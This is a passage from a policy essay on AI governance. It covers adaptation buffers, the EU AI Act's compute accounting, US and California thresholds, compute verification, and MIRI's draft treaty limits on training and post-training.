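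Hacking has no equivalent step, because an attacker may need only a computer and an internet connection. Software companies and the organisations that use their products must provide most of the protection. Epoch AI's experiment with browser fixes suggests their efforts can make a large difference. GLM-5.3 needed only 12 to 48 hours for each of its attacks on Firefox. But according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the same approach failed on Chrome even after the researchers spent about $100,000. They warned that a better model might succeed and urged developers to deliver fixes to users sooner.

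### Adaptation buffers

Toner proposes that governments plan around an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its spread to everyone else. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued earlier for the same general approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which aims to reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent.

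She starts from the falling cost of reproducing any fixed capability, and compares this to an imaginary world where the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Their work would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

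For cybersecurity, Toner's suggestions include helping the operators of power grids and other essential services improve their security, and building the best models' hacking skills into defensive software before attackers have them. For biology, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She is not an expert in either field and presents these as examples.

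Governments can lengthen a buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by encouraging developers to keep their newest models private for a time. They can also start the buffer sooner by testing models for signs that a dangerous skill is about to appear. Toner supports both but disagrees with attempts to prevent the spread indefinitely.

For hacking, the buffer is already only four to seven months in AISI's tests of open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that this leaves defenders less time to prepare. Defenders may get more time before a model that runs on a laptop has the same skill, and they can use that time to test their systems with the large open model.

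Organisations may not act in that time. A hospital, for example, may need more than seven months to replace an old computer system. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also favour resilience, concede that it requires many public bodies to legislate, spend money and work together, and that the US government has a poor record of doing so. Britain has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to identify weaknesses in infrastructure, but the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says organisations are still spending too little.

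Toner accepts that adaptation might sometimes fail. Several new threats might arrive together, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly made models already on people's computers much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, and the conditions for monitoring personal devices could all be met before any government had a workable way to do it. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that societies could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

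## What existing laws and draft agreements choose to monitor

Governments have so far targeted large training runs, which are much easier to monitor than people's laptops. In the European Union and California, a developer takes on legal duties once it has used a certain amount of compute to train a model. These laws rest on the assumptions that the danger lies mainly in the largest models and that training is the time to identify them. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 rests on similar assumptions, but its limits are much lower and inspectors would check the chips.

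### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest it by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced of its time, a standard that rises as AI improves. The Commission will not exempt a model because of its safeguards, so Anthropic could not avoid the duties by pointing to the classifiers that restrict Claude Fable 5.

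A small model that could help with a particular weapon might stay far below the threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a scientific panel alerts it, but usually only once the model exists.

The presumption can apply before training starts. A provider must estimate its total compute before the main pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep counting, because later fine-tuning could push the model past it. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice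 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What counts as training compute

The EU AI Act covers the cumulative compute used for training, which includes post-training. As a general rule, the Commission expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including some inference. For example, a developer that has a model write private training data must count the compute used to write it, even for examples the developer discards.

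By this rule, the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning should count too. They make up 20–25% of the arithmetic in the example given earlier, and the share can be far higher. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes an extreme case. When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

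The Commission leaves several things out of the total:

- Generating training data that is publicly available
- Testing a model without improving it
- Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something
- Training the larger model from which a developer distils a smaller one
- Training helper models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- Repeating calculations to save memory

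Of these exclusions, leaving out the larger model's compute in distillation matters most for a monitoring regime, because it keeps the distilled model's total low. The larger model may have crossed the threshold itself, but a different company could have developed it, or its developer might never offer it in Europe.

Erben and colleagues would count less compute than the Commission does. They would exclude the compute used to generate general-purpose training data with a model, because a developer can reuse that data for other models. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless a regulator asks for it. The reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 could have qualified for this exemption despite its large effect.

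### When a modifier becomes a provider

If the original developer continues to train its model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old total. GLM-5.3, for example, would not count as a new model because it has the same base as GLM-5.2. The developer of a systemic-risk model must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training compute, which the Commission expects to be rare. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and the new training data. According to the law firm Orrick's briefing *EU Commission* (2025), the one-third threshold is an indicative criterion and never applies to the original developer.

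If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used, fixed amounts replace the fraction. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these as a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk.

Most of the dangerous modifications described earlier, such as training away a model's refusals, would fall far below the threshold in either version of the rule. One-third of the pre-training compute for the example 70-billion-parameter model is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fine-tuning run in the same example took 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 5,000 times less. But a company that post-trained another developer's model as heavily as Cursor trained Composer 1.5 would exceed the threshold, since that post-training took more compute than the pre-training.

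The one-third rule spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork, but it measures the compute used for a modification and ignores the effect. The Joint Research Centre has also published an outside study of an alternative, which would classify a modified model as new if its behaviour had changed enough. This would catch more of the dangerous changes that take little compute. But someone would have to test the modified model, and a person who removed safeguards to misuse a model would be unlikely to submit it for testing.

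### American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The lower threshold implied that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

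The order also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as Erben and colleagues describe. About 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision would reach that threshold, and at 40% utilisation they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A separate provision aimed to require American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

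California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Before releasing a model above the threshold, the developer must publish a report on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This last duty is unusual because it covers uses that customers and outside testers cannot see.

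The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

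### Are existing thresholds silent on inference?

Ansari's survey argues that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI do not cover inference. He is right that running a model heavily does not by itself create a duty under these thresholds. A customer could use 10,000 times the usual compute on each answer without triggering one.

Some existing rules partly cover inference. In the EU, the Commission counts inference that produces private training data, including when a developer trains each new model on the improved answers of the last. The American order's hardware threshold was based on a cluster's capacity, so a company would have had to report a qualifying cluster even while using it only for inference. California goes further by requiring developers to assess internal use, but only if they have already crossed the training threshold.

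Erben and colleagues defend this division. They would count inference during training but not inference by customers, because a rule for developers should not depend on what others later do with a model. They acknowledge that a smaller model could then reach advanced capabilities through heavier use without that compute being counted. Ord's two-tier threshold, discussed earlier, is one attempt to close that gap without counting each customer's compute.

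Ansari also cites research on four ways a developer can get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. The Commission's guidelines cover much of the first three, because a developer that builds a model from existing weights has to count the compute that produced them. The guidelines have no equivalent rule for the use of more inference compute.

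The EU's coverage of internal use has a further gap. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. A model used only for AI research inside a laboratory might not meet that test, even though this kind of inference could do the most to weaken a limit on training.

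### Reports and inspections

All these laws depend mainly on developers to calculate and report their own compute. The EU allows an error of 30% either way, so a developer that honestly reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. An error of that size matters little when crossing the threshold only leads to tests and documents.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers estimate their compute twice, once from the hardware they used and once from the size of the model and its data. In the cases they examined, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A regulator could investigate if the estimates differed more than tenfold, or if a model performed far better than its declared compute would suggest. Cloud providers could supply further evidence, but about three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would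 need other governments' help.

These checks can expose careless mistakes, but a developer could pass them by inventing consistent figures. Erben and colleagues accept that direct verification would require giving the regulator, or a third party it trusted, access to the hardware.

Inspectors with that access would find chips doing work that the legal definitions don't count. The Commission's total leaves out failed experiments, and for a model like Olmo 3, the declared total might account for less than a fifth of the computation inspectors found. A regime based on compute accounting would need developers to declare all their work, including work that doesn't count toward any threshold.

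States could move from a reporting rule to an inspection rule in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might first declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and then, over the next month, those with more than 10,000. The first stage would cover clusters of about the same size as the revoked American order did, but foreign inspectors would then verify the declarations.

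### Three activities under the MIRI draft

The draft treats pre-training, post-training and inference differently. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer must first hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. During the run, the treaty's technical body can ask for saved versions of the model and halt training if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

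For models that exist when the treaty takes effect, the draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. It limits post-training because states cannot stop people from running published models but might still prevent large modifications.

DeepSeek-R1's post-training took 147,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran at 5–20% of their peak speed, as Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, that comes to between 2.6 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the draft, a similar run would need approval but would be at or below the limit. The draft's limits apply to each run separately, whereas the EU adds up all the training a model has received. Negotiators would have to decide whether a developer could post-train the same model several times, staying just below the limit each time.

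The treaty would let people keep using existing models, however much compute went into them. If it took effect today, people could still use GLM-5.3, including its hacking skills. Scher and colleagues accept that a model able to cause a catastrophe through inference would also need controls on its use, and that these would be more invasive.

### What 16 chips can do

The treaty's limits on training depend on its hardware limit of 16 H100s. States must declare larger clusters within 120 days, but smaller ones stay unmonitored, so setting the training limits required checking how much training 16 chips could do.

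They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at that precision, twice its 16-bit speed. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer can't reduce its operation count by using less precise numbers.

- Speed of the cluster: 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second
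- Time to 10²² FLOP: 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- Time to 10²⁴ FLOP: 100 times as long, or two years

The table extends the calculation to the other thresholds.

| Training compute | Time on 16 H100s | What happens above this amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | MIRI draft: inspectors must approve the run |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | MIRI draft: ban on post-training existing models. EU: the model probably counts as general-purpose, which brings documentation duties |
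| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | MIRI draft: ban on training |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | EU: presumption of systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 years | California: published safety reports |

The hardware limit protects the ban on new models fairly well. A secret run would take two years, and MIRI points out that a run that long would be unprecedented and might be detected. The model might also be out of date by the time the run finished.

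The hardware limit does much less to enforce the ban on post-training, because an undeclared but legal cluster could exceed 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. Reinforcement learning would take longer because it uses chips less efficiently. At 20% of their 16-bit peak, the same chips would need about a year. Still, the draft relies more on voluntary compliance for post-training than for any other activity, since inspectors may be unable to check whether people obey the rule. MIRI acknowledges that states might have to lower the hardware limit to eight H100s, but also that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor even clusters of 16.

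### Why the limits are so low

The limits are low because, as MIRI acknowledges, nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Developers can use small experiments to predict how well a larger model will guess the next piece of text, but MIRI notes that these predictions are of little help in judging what the model will be able to do in the world. They also hold only if algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

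MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. It describes its numbers as a gamble. States would be betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms available when the treaty begins, and that 10²² FLOP will remain too little even if some people continue forbidden research in secret. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure partly because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless, and partly because hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident.

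The limits also allow for progress before the treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagines would be one or two years after the draft. If algorithms improved threefold a year until then, a run at the limit could produce a model about as capable as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

One objection is that the limits are too low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $1 million, so the ban would affect universities and small companies as well as the largest developers. It would forbid new models weaker than those people already use, and stopping them would prevent little harm with current algorithms. MIRI accepts that setting the limit too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. Higher limits would also be easier to enforce, because a run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one on 1,000, but MIRI deliberately gave this advantage little weight.

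By contrast, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for MIRI's ban, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, about as many as regulators could examine properly, and to review the threshold twice a year.

The two proposals have different purposes. Under the EU's rules, a regulator that misses a model can still designate it later, so a high threshold does little harm. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building a model that it thinks nobody could control, and that mistake could not be corrected afterwards. Scher and colleagues point out that states have accepted limits below what they already had, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the major powers to scrap dozens of warships. But those governments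 could count one another's ships and knew what a battleship could do. Governments negotiating over AI would have to give up something valuable without knowing how close they were to the danger, and only those that already share much of MIRI's fear are likely to accept a limit of 10²⁴.
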